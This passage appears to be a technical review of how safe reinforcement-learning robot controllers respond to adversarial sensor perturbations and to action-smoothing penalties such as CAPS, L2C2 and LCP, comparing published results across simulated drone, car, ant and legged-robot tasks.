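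A robot with low reward and low cost could even have crashed at the start, since an episode that ends early leaves little time to earn reward or incur cost. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, found that total cost could be misleading in this way on Drone-Circle. As the attack grew, the average cost per step rose from 0.092 to 0.264, and the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. At the larger attack sizes, total cost fell because the drones had less time to break the rules.

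The evidence from Ant-Circle is weaker because an ant can earn nothing from the formula above in several ways. It can stand still, walk straight through the centre, or move in opposite directions around the circle so that the rewards cancel out. Recordings of position and episode length would settle the question for both tasks.

### How chasing reward could remove it

Liu and colleagues blame the direction in which the regulariser changes the policy. The added loss for a true state $s$ and a false reading $\hat{s}$ is

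$$\lambda\, D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|\hat{s})\big)$$

Training treats the robot's current response to the true state, $\pi(\cdot|s)$, as a fixed target. It adjusts only the response to the false reading, $\hat{s}$, so the robot learns to react to $\hat{s}$ as it already reacts to $s$.

The reward-based adversary selects readings that prompt more rewarding actions than the true state does. According to Liu and colleagues, the regulariser then makes the robot behave in high-reward states as it does in lower-reward ones. The robot stops trying the actions that lead to high-reward states, so it gathers little experience there and has less chance to learn their value. The cost-based adversary can have a similar effect, because in a tempting problem the costly actions are often the rewarding ones.

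Suppose a drone passes three neighbouring points on the track, A, B and C. It uses a thrust of 2 at A and C and 5 at B, and more thrust earns more reward. A false reading can make each point look like an adjacent one. When the drone is at A or C, the reward-based adversary makes it read B, and training pulls the thrust at B down towards 2. When the drone is at B, the most rewarding reading is B itself, so the regulariser adds no penalty and doesn't raise the thrust at A or C. If ordinary learning finds a better action at one point, the regulariser tends to undo the improvement.

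The action-change adversary also pulls the thrust at B down when the drone is at A or C. But when the drone is at B, the reading that changes its action most is A or C, so training pulls the thrust at that reading up towards 5. This version therefore evens out the drone's behaviour by both raising and lowering thrust, whereas the reward-based version only lowers it.

### Cases that test the explanation

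The drone and ant results fit this account well. In all four tasks, the action-change version earned the most reward and the reward-based version earned the least, though on Ant-Circle it was lowest by only 0.02.

The results also count against a simpler explanation, that the penalty was just too large. The action-change adversary searches for the reading that maximises the penalty itself, so for any given policy and weight, its penalty should be at least as large as the other two, provided the search works. If size alone caused the collapse, the action-change version should have failed first, but it kept about 85% of the clean reward on Drone-Circle and at least 95% everywhere else.

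The reward-based version kept 98% of the clean reward on Car-Run and 94% on Car-Circle. These results are harder to explain, because the downward pull should have affected the cars too, and they faced larger perturbations than the drones and ants. Liu and colleagues describe the car tasks as simpler and easier to train. Perhaps a car learns to drive well in many states at once, faster than the regulariser can undo that learning, but they did not test this.

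They also do not list the regularisation weight among their settings or report what happens when it changes. The drone might have worked with a lower weight, and the cars might have failed with a higher one. Their explanation describes a plausible way the regulariser could do harm, but it does not predict which robots will collapse.

One could test this explanation by reversing the update, so that the response to the true state moves towards the response to the false reading. If the explanation is right, the reward-based adversary should then help the robot find rewarding actions, though it would probably also make the robot less safe. Another test is to switch the regulariser on only after the robot has explored. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) keeps a similar term at zero early in training, but its agents have no safety limit.

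### Training under attack instead

Liu and colleagues compared the regularisers with adversarial training, in which the robot acts on false readings while it gathers experience. Andam and colleagues class such methods as attack-driven, because the policy trains on perturbed trajectories. Adversarial training adds no penalty for changing behaviour. It applies the usual PPO-Lagrangian update to the rewards and costs that followed from the robot's actions under attack, so a drone that does nothing earns no reward, however steady it is.

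Liu and colleagues trained one version against the cost-raising adversary and another against the reward-raising adversary. The table shows how much clean reward each kept compared with the unprotected robot. The remaining columns give the mean cost under cost-raising or reward-raising attacks, whichever was higher.

| Task | Clean reward kept, trained against cost / reward attack | Attacked cost, unprotected | Attacked cost, action-change regulariser | Attacked cost, trained against cost attack | Attacked cost, trained against reward attack |
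|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 90% / 89% | 184.1 | 13.8 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Drone-Run | 76% / 65% | 79.0 | 52.4 | 13.5 | 6.6 |
| Ant-Run | 88% / 85% | 120.7 | 122.7 | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 60% / 61% | 89.2 | 126.3 | 9.0 | 2.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 44% / 51% | 24.1 | 72.8 | 11.2 | 6.8 |
| Ant-Circle | 65% / 66% | 80.6 | 82.2 | 9.0 | 5.7 |

Neither version collapsed, and both greatly reduced the cost under attack. The action-change regulariser preserved clean reward better, but it made the robots little or no safer under attack, except on Car-Run. On Drone-Circle, the regularised drone's cost under attack was three times that of the unprotected drone. The cost-raising attack reduced the unprotected drone's reward from 707 to 153, while the regularised drone earned 339 under the same attack. The attack may have disrupted the unprotected drone's flight so much that it spent less time breaking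 the rule.

Adversarial training did not make the robots fully safe either. Of the agents trained against the cost attack, only the one on Car-Run stayed within the limit of 5 under both attacks. Agents trained against the reward attack did so on Car-Run, Ant-Run and Car-Circle.

Liu and colleagues prove that a policy that respects the limit under the worst cost-raising adversary also respects it under every other allowed perturbation. This guarantee does not carry over directly to the experiments. The Car-Circle agent trained against the cost-raising attack had a mean cost of 1.4 under that attack but 9.0 under the reward-raising one. The cost-raising attack had evidently missed some worse readings because it relies on a learned estimate of future cost and a limited gradient search.

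The good results of adversarial training do not prove that the Kullback–Leibler term caused the collapses. The two methods also gather data differently, and in the published algorithms only adversarial training gradually increases the size of the perturbations. Isolating the term's effect would require adding it to adversarial training and changing nothing else.

Liu and colleagues repeated adversarial training with a second base learner, FOCOPS, on the two car tasks. The adversarially trained cars kept 88% to 101% of the clean reward of an unprotected FOCOPS car. Their mean cost under the cost-raising and reward-raising attacks was at most 1.6, compared with 25 to 49 for the unprotected cars. The loss of reward on Car-Circle was much smaller than with PPO-Lagrangian, so the loss from adversarial training depends partly on the learner. However, the FOCOPS car also started from a lower reward,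 304 against 447, so it had less reward to lose.

### The same kind of policy without the regulariser

A year later, much of the same group tested the action-change and cost-based regularisers again on Ball-Circle, Car-Circle, Drone-Run and Ant-Run, in *Towards Robust and Safe Reinforcement Learning with Benign Off-policy Data* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023). Neither collapsed. The cost-based version earned 547 on Ant-Run, up from 383 in the 2022 experiments, though the training settings differed somewhat. The 2023 experiments did not include the reward-based version or Ant-Circle, where the cost-based version had collapsed, so they neither confirm nor contradict the main finding.

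Two collapses did occur under adversarial training, which has no penalty for responding differently to false readings. These runs used CVPO, an off-policy method that reuses stored experience, instead of PPO, which relies on fresh experience. The adversarially trained agents earned rewards of 0.42 on Car-Circle and 4.35 on Ball-Circle, against 297 and 622 for unprotected CVPO agents. Their costs were zero without an attack and at most 0.11 under attack.

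On Drone-Run and Ant-Run, the same method kept 64% and 49% of the clean reward, but the agents had mean costs of 38 and 79 even without an attack. The method thus produced agents that did almost nothing in two tasks and agents that were reckless in the other two. Adversarial training therefore does not always prevent degenerate caution. It worked with PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS, which learn from the data they have just collected, but failed when the researchers applied the same procedure to stored data.

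The same paper introduces SAFER, a two-stage training method that does not attack the robot while it gathers data. SAFER first uses estimates of reward and cost to compute improved action probabilities for each stored state. It then trains the policy to reproduce these probabilities whether it receives the true reading or a false one chosen by the cost-raising adversary. It also limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old policy's response to the true reading and the new policy's response to the false one.

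SAFER therefore makes nearly the same comparison as the cost-based regulariser that failed on Ant-Circle, yet it did not collapse in any of the four tasks. It kept between 56% and 98% of the unprotected agents' clean reward, and its mean cost under the cost-raising and reward-raising attacks was at most 2.0. Liu and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

| Training method | Drone-Run, clean reward | Ant-Run, mean reward over clean and attacked tests |
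|---|---|---|
| Full SAFER | 193 | 522 |
| No training on true readings | 0 | 46 |
| No limit on the divergence | 76 | 146 |
| No imitation of improved actions on false readings | 158 | 179 |

When the drone was not trained on true sensor readings, its reward and cost were both exactly zero, with or without an attack. The proposed explanation is that training only on false readings does not determine how a robot should behave when its sensors are correct. If an adversary can make two states look alike, policies that differ in one of those states can behave identically under attack.

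Removing the limit on the divergence also reduced reward in both tasks. A Kullback–Leibler term guided by a cost-raising adversary can therefore help a robot learn. Unlike the 2022 regulariser, SAFER's term has a weight that adjusts automatically and falls when the divergence is below the limit. SAFER also teaches the robot to respond to false readings with improved actions, whereas the 2022 regulariser copied the robot's current behaviour. When the researchers removed SAFER's imitation of improved actions, the ant lost about two-thirds of its reward. That fits the idea that copying current behaviour limits a robot's performance, although removing the divergence limit reduced the ant's reward even more.

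### Later tests by other groups

Other researchers have since used adversarial training on similar tasks without seeing a collapse. In *TCRL*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained balls and cars on Run and Circle with ten seeds. Training against the cost-raising adversary kept 69% to 94% of clean reward. They also tested the robots against a new attack that strengthens over time. On Ball-Run, the mean cost under this attack was 242 for an unprotected ball and 29 for the trained one. On Car-Circle, training didn't reduce the cost under attack, which was 2.8 with training and 2.7 without, and it raised the clean cost from 0.2 to 3.7.

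The results from Xu and colleagues support adversarial training with PPO-Lagrangian on simple robots. They provide no evidence about the 2022 collapses on Drone-Run and Ant-Circle, because the study included neither drones nor ants and did not test a divergence regulariser.

Fan and colleagues came closer to checking those failures. They tested robots that Liu and colleagues had released, including all three regularised versions, but excluded the reward-based Drone-Run agent because its clean return was close to zero. This confirms that the released drone earns almost no reward, but it is not a replication, because Fan and colleagues did not train a new one. None of the three later papers retrained the reward-based version, so the evidence for its collapse on Drone-Run comes only from the original five training runs.

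For the other robots, Fan and colleagues designed an attack that needs no access to the victim's network. The attacker learns what safe behaviour looks like from 20 recorded episodes and then searches for false readings that should lead away from it. At a perturbation size of 0.10, the mean costs were:

| Version | Car-Circle | Drone-Circle | Drone-Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
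| Adversarial training, cost attack | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Adversarial training, reward attack | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Regulariser, action-change | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Regulariser, cost-based | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Regulariser, reward-based | 31.3 | 13.8 | excluded |

The regularised robots incurred less cost than the adversarially trained ones in every column, reversing the earlier ranking. On Drone-Run, adversarial training made the drone more dangerous than it was with no protection. Fan and colleagues used perturbations two to four times as large as those in the 2022 training settings, which may have exceeded what the adversarially trained robots were trained to handle. They also tested only one trained robot for each entry, so differences between training runs could account for part of the result.

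On Car-Circle, the car trained with the cost-based regulariser had a cost of 0.8 under one attack but a mean cost of 91 in the 2022 tests, where the perturbations were smaller but the attacker had access to the car's own cost estimates. The low cost therefore does not mean the car is safe. It may mean only that the attack was badly matched to the car.

Regularisation also reduced clean performance in these tests. On Drone-Run, Fan and colleagues report a clean return of 553 for the regularised family, against 1,137 for the unprotected drone. A drone that flies more slowly has more room below its speed limit, so some of its apparent robustness may come from doing the task less well. Fan and colleagues describe a milder version of this effect on Car-Run, where cars trained with FOCOPS drove more slowly than the PPO-Lagrangian car and had returns 7% to 15% lower. At perturbations of up to 0.10,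 the attack caused no violations in these cars.

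## When does smoothing a policy stop it from responding?

Liu and colleagues used their regularisers to protect robots from false sensor readings. Engineers use very similar penalties to stop a robot's motors from jittering. These penalties work well when they remove only changes in action that the task doesn't need, but if they also suppress necessary changes, the policy can become almost constant. In one experiment, a simulated ant ended up sending its motors nearly the same command at every step.

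### Why robots jitter

*Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) reproduced the problem in a task with no noise or complicated physics. The agent sees the gap between its position and a target, then moves by any amount it chooses, so the best action equals the gap. The trained agents behaved more like a switch, making large moves in one direction or the other. For example, if the gap is 0.2 and the agent only makes moves of size 1, the gap becomes −0.8, then 0.2 again, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

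The reward usually doesn't depend on how abruptly an agent acts, so little in training discourages abrupt actions. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (Kobayashi and Yamanaka, 2026) points out that the policy learns from an estimate of future reward, and errors in that estimate can also push it towards extreme actions. On a real robot, a little sensor noise is then enough to trigger them.

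Jitter wastes power and wears out hardware. In test flights by Mysore and colleagues, a drone controller trained with an elaborate reward drew 22.9 amps on average, compared with 8.1 for a conventional controller. If a filter is added to smooth the motor commands, a network trained without one may over-correct, because its commands take effect differently from how they did in training. One filter that Mysore and colleagues tried caused a complete loss of control even in the simple task above. They therefore added a penalty on the policy itself.

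### How steep a policy needs to be

Most smoothing methods try to limit a policy's Lipschitz constant, which measures how steeply its actions can change. A policy is Lipschitz continuous if some number $K$ satisfies

$$\lVert \pi(s_1) - \pi(s_2)\rVert \le K\,\lVert s_1 - s_2\rVert$$

for every pair of states, and the smallest such $K$ is its Lipschitz constant. The sensitivity $L$ in Liu and colleagues' safety bound is the same idea applied to action probabilities.

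Suppose a controller brakes a car as it approaches a wall. The brakes are off at 2 metres or more and fully on at 1 metre or less, and in between the force rises linearly from 0 to 1 as the car gets closer. The controller has a Lipschitz constant of 1 per metre, so a sensor error of 10 centimetres changes the braking force by at most 0.1. The same error has no effect when the car is far from the wall.

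Suppose an engineer requires $K = 0.1$ everywhere. If the brakes are fully on at 1 metre, they must still be at least 10% on at 10 metres. If they are off at 2 metres, they can be at most 20% on when the car reaches the wall. A global limit of $K = 1$ would allow the right response but also allow the brakes to flicker by 0.1 on an open road.

Local Lipschitz continuity avoids this conflict by allowing a different constant in each neighbourhood of states. The car could have $K = 1$ near the wall and $K$ close to zero elsewhere. But nobody knows in advance which states require a walking robot to react sharply.

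Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, built global limits on the policy's Lipschitz constant into the network. They tested these limits on swinging a pendulum upright with a motor, where the best policy flips the torque abruptly at certain angles and speeds. With a limit of 4, the final reward was −157, compared with −153 with no limit. The limited policy also kept the pendulum upright despite a delay of a tenth of a second, which the unlimited policy could not do. A limit of 3 harmed performance, probably because no policy that smooth can do the task well.

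However, networks with the same numerical limit can differ in how sensitive they are to their input. On the video game Pong, Barbara and colleagues found that networks using spectral normalisation never learned to win with a limit of 20 or less, while a more flexible design succeeded with a limit of 10. Spectral normalisation caps how much each layer can amplify its input, and the network's limit is the product of these caps. This product can be far above the network's true sensitivity, so a network with a nominal limit of 20 may be much flatter in practice.

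### The two terms of CAPS

The penalty from Mysore and colleagues, called CAPS (Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness), changes the training objective to

$$J(\pi) - \lambda_T \lVert \pi(s_t) - \pi(s_{t+1})\rVert - \lambda_S \lVert \pi(s_t) - \pi(\bar s_t)\rVert$$

The temporal term, with weight $\lambda_T$, compares the actions at two successive states. The spatial term, with weight $\lambda_S$, compares the action at the current state with the action at a similar state $\bar s_t$, which the algorithm creates by adding random noise to $s_t$. A constant policy makes both terms zero.

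Shen, Li and colleagues (2020) had already proposed SR²L, a term similar to the spatial term, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*. Much like Zhang and colleagues' regulariser, it searches a small region around each state for the reading that changes the action most. Average reward rose on all four simulated tasks, and reward fell more slowly as sensor errors grew. They chose the term's weight by searching between 0.01 and 100.

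On the real drone, CAPS cut the current from 22.9 to 4.9 amps, but the average tracking error rose from 5.2 to 9.3 degrees per second. With the spatial term alone, the error was 14.9. Mysore and colleagues considered the error with both terms acceptable for flight, and all their smoothed controllers were fit to fly. But the team first had to add a reward for minimum thrust, because the smoothed agents had kept the motors below 20% of their peak in simulation and the real drone needed about 30% thrust to counter gravity.

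### How the temporal term can flatten a policy

Kobayashi (2022), in *L2C2*, argues that the temporal term can do more than remove jitter. It links each action to the next throughout the episode, which Kobayashi says keeps the policy in "the vicinity of a certain stationary policy". "Stationary" here means independent of the state, which we called a constant policy above.

The triangle inequality makes the argument precise. If $a_1, \dots, a_T$ are the actions in an episode, then

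$$\lVert a_1 - a_T\rVert \le \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \lVert a_t - a_{t+1}\rVert$$

The right-hand side is the episode's total temporal penalty before weighting. If that total is 0.5, no two actions in the episode can differ by more than 0.5. Sensor noise creates similar links, so a perfectly noise-proof policy must be constant.

Whether a temporal penalty is harmful depends partly on how often the action has to change and on the penalty's formula. The braking car has to go from 0 to 1 only once, so its total penalty is 1, which may be well worth accepting. A walking robot has to swing its legs back and forth all the time, so it is penalised at every stride. Kobayashi's version of CAPS uses half the squared difference, so the penalty for a change from 0 to 1 is 0.5 if it happens in one step and only 0.05 in total if it takes ten equal steps.

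Kobayashi trained agents on four simulated tasks with noisy sensors, using 18 random seeds. The table gives the mean reward, then the average change in action from one step to the next. L2C2 is Kobayashi's alternative, described below.

| Task | No smoothing | CAPS | L2C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum swing-up | 650 / 0.084 | 240 / 0.026 | 694 / 0.075 |
| Reaching arm | 14.7 / 0.132 | −1.6 / 0.003 | 15.4 / 0.096 |
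| Hopper | 1,562 / 0.157 | 762 / 0.004 | 2,092 / 0.174 |
| Ant | 2,724 / 0.635 | 911 / 0.002 | 2,763 / 0.531 |

The ant trained with CAPS changed its action by 0.002 per step. If its motor commands run from −1 to 1, a motor would need about 1,000 steps at that rate to go from one extreme to the other. The ant can't have been walking normally, although Kobayashi does not describe how it moved.

These results don't show that the temporal term alone was responsible. Kobayashi took the weights and noise scale from the published CAPS code without tuning them for each task, and notes that better settings might have avoided the problem. The spatial term used a noise scale of 0.2, while the ant's sensor noise was 0.001, so it penalised differences between actions across a range about 200 times wider than the ant's sensor errors. When Mysore and colleagues tuned CAPS for their own version of the ant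 task, it raised the mean reward with all four learning algorithms they tried.

*Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence about the temporal term because it leaves out the spatial term. Its agent had to follow a moving target, with temporal weights ranging from 0.05 to 3. At high weights the agent failed to follow the target, and at low weights it zigzagged. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, the temporal term reduced the average reward from 13,060 to 10,126.

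### Smoothing between one state and the next

L2C2 stands for "locally Lipschitz continuous constraint". It replaces both CAPS terms with a comparison inside a small box of states, which has the current state $s$ at its centre and the next state $s'$ at one corner. The algorithm picks a point in the box by scaling each coordinate of the step from $s$ to $s'$ by a random number $u_i$ between −1 and 1:

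$$\tilde s_i = s_i + u_i\,(s'_i - s_i)$$

It then penalises the difference between the policy's action distributions at $s$ and $\tilde s$, with a weight that falls as the point gets further from the centre:

$$w = \frac{\lambda}{\max_i |u_i| + \nu}$$

The small constant $\nu$ prevents division by zero. In the 2022 experiments, the weight ranged from 1 at the centre to 0.01 at the edge. The robot must therefore act consistently when its reading is slightly wrong, but it is much freer to act differently by the time it reaches $s'$.

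The box's width adapts to the task without tuning, growing when the robot's state changes quickly and shrinking when the robot barely moves. Successive boxes still overlap, so L2C2 weakens the links between actions without removing them. A constant policy still has a penalty of zero.

In Kobayashi's tests, L2C2 avoided the collapse on all four tasks, but it smoothed far less than CAPS. On the ant task, it sometimes delayed or prevented learning, apparently because smoother actions reduce exploration.

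### Penalising zigzags instead of changes

Lee and colleagues kept the comparison over time but changed what it measures. Their method, Grad-CAPS, penalises the difference between two successive changes in action:

$$\lVert (a_t - a_{t-1}) - (a_{t+1} - a_t)\rVert$$

The penalty is zero for a steady turn of the steering wheel and large for a turn left and then right. The robot could still reduce the penalty by making every change smaller, so the method also divides it by the net change over the two steps. A move of +15 followed by −10 scores 25/5 = 5, while +15 followed by +10 scores 5/25 = 0.2. Shrinking the zigzag to +3 and −2 still gives a score of 5.

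The implemented formula loses part of this advantage. To avoid dividing by a number near zero, it multiplies by a function of the net change that levels off at 1. If a motor's commands lie between −1 and 1, its net change is at most 2 and the multiplier stays between about 0.46 and 1. Making every change smaller therefore still lowers the penalty, so some pressure towards a constant policy remains.

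Grad-CAPS still earned a much higher average reward than CAPS on Half-Cheetah (13,092), but it reduced the average change in action by only about 10%, compared with 39% for CAPS. On a simulated humanoid, Grad-CAPS raised reward from 7,530 to 8,014 and cut the average change in action by a third.

### Limiting the policy's gradient

Lipschitz-constrained policies, or LCP, penalise steepness directly. *DAMP* (2026), which uses the method to train a humanoid, gives the penalty as

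$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \nabla_s \log \pi(a|s)\rVert^2\right]$$

For a single motor whose commands follow a bell curve with mean $m(s)$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, this is the average of $m'(s)^2/\sigma^2$, where $m'(s)$ is the slope of the mean. It is essentially Zhang and colleagues' penalty when sensor errors are extremely small.

In the braking example, with the car equally likely to be anywhere within 10 metres of the wall, the average squared slope is 0.1. Spreading the same rise in force over 5 metres would cut it to 0.02. The penalty is therefore smaller for early, gradual reactions and very large for a sharp reaction over a few centimetres. Training can also reduce the penalty by making the policy more random. Doubling $\sigma$ cuts the penalty to a quarter without changing the mean action, which engineers often use on the finished robot.

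LCP needs a lot of memory during training because it computes gradients of gradients. Shin, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, replaced it with spectral normalisation and got comparable results on a humanoid with much less memory. Spectral normalisation, which failed at Pong, is therefore not too restrictive for every task.

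LipsNet builds an adjustable limit on steepness into the network. As Kobayashi and Yamanaka describe it, the network computes the gradient of its output and rescales the output to a chosen steepness. A learned coefficient sets that steepness, and training penalises large coefficients, so the policy should stay steep only where the extra reward outweighs the penalty. The coefficient can also depend on the state, which makes the limit local. However, the robot has to compute the gradient every time it acts, which may be too slow for a small onboard computer.

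A uniform limit is also a poor match for a robot's body. In *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026) note that a humanoid's legs have to react quickly to uneven ground while its arms should stay steady. They allow the leg joints 30 times the acceleration of the arm joints, and penalise the robot only once it reaches 70% of a limit. In simulation, the upper-body commands changed at an average rate of 0.65, compared with 1.76 with LCP and 4.57 with a simple penalty in the reward. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) similarly extends LCP by setting different limits for different directions of change in the observations.

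Training can also smooth the estimate of future reward without penalising the policy's own steepness. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty*, where they trained robots against unfavourable changes of state. Their simulated ant ended with a higher reward than one trained the same way without the smoothing.

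### Comparing an action with its prediction

CAPS and L2C2 both invent nearby states, some of which the robot might never encounter. Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, use only states that the robot has visited. Their method, ASAP, treats two states as similar if both could have followed from the same previous state. It trains a predictor $p$ to guess the next action from the previous state, and penalises the policy for departing from the guess:

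$$\lVert \pi(s_t) - p(s_{t-1})\rVert^2$$

This term doesn't automatically favour a constant policy. If neither the robot nor its surroundings behaved randomly, a good predictor could forecast every action, and the term wouldn't penalise even a sharp response. The braking car, for example, could slam on its brakes at the same distance each time. The term does penalise reactions to surprises, such as a sudden shove, which may be the reactions a robot needs most.

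ASAP also includes a version of the Grad-CAPS term. The table gives the mean return, then a frequency-based measure of jitter, for agents that Kwak and Hwang trained with PPO on two simulated walking tasks.

| Method | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 2,902 / 1.71 | 2,654 / 1.76 |
| CAPS | 2,362 / 0.28 | 2,179 / 0.57 |
| L2C2 | 2,345 / 1.34 | 2,014 / 1.69 |
| Grad-CAPS | 2,737 / 0.19 | 1,967 / 0.34 |
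| ASAP | 2,691 / 0.18 | 3,128 / 0.35 |

The returns have standard deviations of roughly 1,000, so most differences between them are uncertain, but the differences in jitter are clearer. CAPS removed most of the jitter without a collapse, while L2C2 removed only 4% of it on Walker and still had a lower mean return. With a second learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, L2C2 agents had more jitter than unsmoothed agents on four of six tasks.

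ASAP can also hinder learning. On a task in which a simulated arm lifts a cube, the average return barely changed, but its standard deviation rose from 15 to 32. Kwak and Hwang think the smoothing limited exploration and left some training runs unfinished.

### Three faults in the original L2C2

Kobayashi and Yamanaka trace L2C2's weak smoothing to three faults in how the 2022 version carried out the idea.

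The distance measure makes the weight depend on the largest of the random numbers $u_i$ in absolute value. With many sensor readings, the largest is almost always close to 1, and with 30 readings it averages 0.97. Nearly every sampled point is therefore treated as being at the edge of the box, where the weight is lowest. The new version raises the distance to a power that grows with the number of readings, which spreads the distances out again. The formula is meant to give an average weight ten times the minimum, but it relies on an approximation that is rough for the settings in the experiments, and the true average is nearer four times the minimum.

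Another fault in the original was that it measured the difference between policies with the Hellinger distance, which cannot exceed 1. Once two action distributions are far apart, moving them slightly closer hardly changes this distance, so training gets almost no signal to bring them together. For two bell curves of equal width, the signal is about 450 times weaker when their means are eight standard deviations apart than when they are two apart. Training therefore barely smoothed the steepest parts of the policy, which needed it most. The redesign uses a form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, whose signal keeps growing as the distributions move apart.

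The last fault was averaging. A Lipschitz constant describes the steepest place in a region, but the original penalty averaged over all the data in a training batch and kept smoothing places that were already smooth. The new version combines the individual penalties $\ell_i$, including their weights, as

$$T \ln \sum_i \exp(\ell_i / T)$$

with $T$ set to their average. Suppose nine data points have a penalty of 0.5 and one has a penalty of 5.5. With ordinary averaging, each point has a 10% influence on the update. With the new formula, the worst point has about 94%.

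### Tests of the redesign

Kobayashi and Yamanaka first varied the regularisation weight on a simulated ant, with 20 random seeds for each setting. The original L2C2 smoothed the policy only slightly, and changing its weight made little difference. The redesigned version smoothed more as the weight rose, but the ant's return fell because the task rewards speed. The ants still learned to walk at every weight tested.

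They then compared the methods on a double pendulum, a hopper and a 15-segment swimming robot, using two learning algorithms and 20 seeds. The redesigned version reduced jitter in all six combinations and raised the return in five. Adding any one of the three changes to the original did not significantly improve it, but removing one from the full redesign made it markedly worse. The new distance measure mattered least. LCP, which accounts only for extremely small sensor errors, left one of the double pendulums jittering under ordinary noise.

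For the final test, Kobayashi and Yamanaka trained a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, in simulation for 20,000 iterations and then gave the real robot six velocity commands in each of ten trials. At 8,000 iterations, the redesigned method followed commands less accurately than the others. By the end of training, its accuracy was close to that of the unsmoothed robot, with smoother joint movements and less mechanical work. In a video demonstration with the sideways speed doubled and no pauses between commands, the unsmoothed robot fell and the smoothed one stayed upright.

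A simplified version of L2C2, which other groups have used on humanoids, got worse on almost every measure between 8,000 and 20,000 iterations. Kobayashi and Yamanaka suggest that its weak smoothing destabilised training, but that can't be the full explanation, because the robot with no smoothing improved over the same period. The ten trials also seem to have used only one trained policy per method, so the decline could be specific to that training run.

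Even without the quadruped result, the evidence doesn't support lowering $\lambda$ whenever a smoothed robot performs badly. Lee and colleagues' agent zigzagged at low weights, and the original L2C2 reduced mean return on Walker but left nearly all the jitter. L2C2's penalty gave almost no signal where the policy was steepest, and changing the weight would not have fixed that.

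## Why do heavily penalised robots learn to stand still, and does phasing the penalties in help?

CAPS and similar methods penalise changes in a policy's actions. Designers of walking robots also subtract penalties for motor torque, jerky movement and collisions from the reward, because a robot trained without them may thrash about in ways that would damage real hardware. A robot can avoid almost all of these penalties by standing still, and if they are heavy, it often learns to do just that. Many groups therefore start with weak penalties and strengthen them during training. This can help if walking would get more reward than standing but the robot has not yet learned to walk. It does not fix a reward function that makes standing still the best choice.

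### A short calculation

Let $x$ measure how far a robot has progressed from standing still ($x = 0$) to a full walk ($x = 1$). Half-formed steps mostly make a robot stumble, so suppose the reward for walking is $x^2$. At $x = 0.2$ the robot gets only 4% of the full reward. The penalties start with the first movement. Suppose a full walk costs 0.3 for torque, 0.2 for jerk and 0.1 for collisions, and that these costs grow in proportion to $x$. Writing $w$ for their total, the robot's net reward is

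$$x^2 - w x$$

With $w = 0.6$, a full walk earns 0.4 and standing earns 0. But at $x = 0.2$ the slope of the net reward is $2x - w = -0.2$, so moving slightly more lowers the reward. An algorithm that improves the policy in small steps will reduce the movement from there until the robot stands still. Standing is then a local optimum, better than every similar policy but worse than a full walk. With $w = 1.2$, a full walk earns −0.2, and standing is the true optimum.

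A penalty schedule, often called a curriculum, multiplies $w$ by a factor that rises from 0 to 1 during training. While the factor is near 0, almost any extra movement helps. The table is for a factor that rises slowly enough for the robot to learn a full walk first.

| Penalty weight $w$ | Net reward of a full walk | Full penalties from the start, beginning at $x = 0.2$ | Slow schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
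| 0.3 | 0.7 | Walks | Walks |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | Stands still | Walks |
| 1.2 | −0.2 | Stands still | Keeps walking, although standing would earn more |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | Stands still | Walks at first, then stops |

At $w = 1.2$, standing still earns more than walking, but the robot trained with the schedule keeps walking because it would have to pass through clumsier gaits that earn less than either. The schedule therefore hasn't corrected the badly weighted reward, and a training algorithm that explored more widely would teach the robot to stop. At $w = 2.5$, even small changes to the policy lead back to standing once the factor exceeds 0.8.

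### From ANYmal to Solo12

Phasing in the penalties goes back to Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), who trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in simulation for *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*. Low penalties on torque and joint speed led to unnatural movements, while high ones made the robot stand still, which they call "a good local minimum". Their network outputs target positions for the joints, so an untrained robot already stands. This avoids many early falls but starts training close to that local minimum.

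Hwangbo and colleagues multiplied every penalty by a factor $k$, leaving only the terms for the task itself, such as the error in following a commanded velocity, at full strength. The factor starts at 0.3 and changes after each training iteration:

$$k_{j+1} = k_j^{\,0.997}$$

Under this rule, the penalty multiplier reaches 0.41 after 100 iterations, 0.76 after 500 and 0.94 after 1,000. The recommended starting value is one that prevents the robot from standing still, which a designer can check by watching the first hundred iterations. After training with this schedule, the real ANYmal followed velocity commands with an average error of 0.143 metres per second, compared with 0.231 for the best earlier controller. That controller was hand-designed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the schedule.

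Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, provide a more direct test. Their small four-legged robot earned a reward proportional to

$$e^{-\lVert v_{\text{command}} - v\rVert^2}$$

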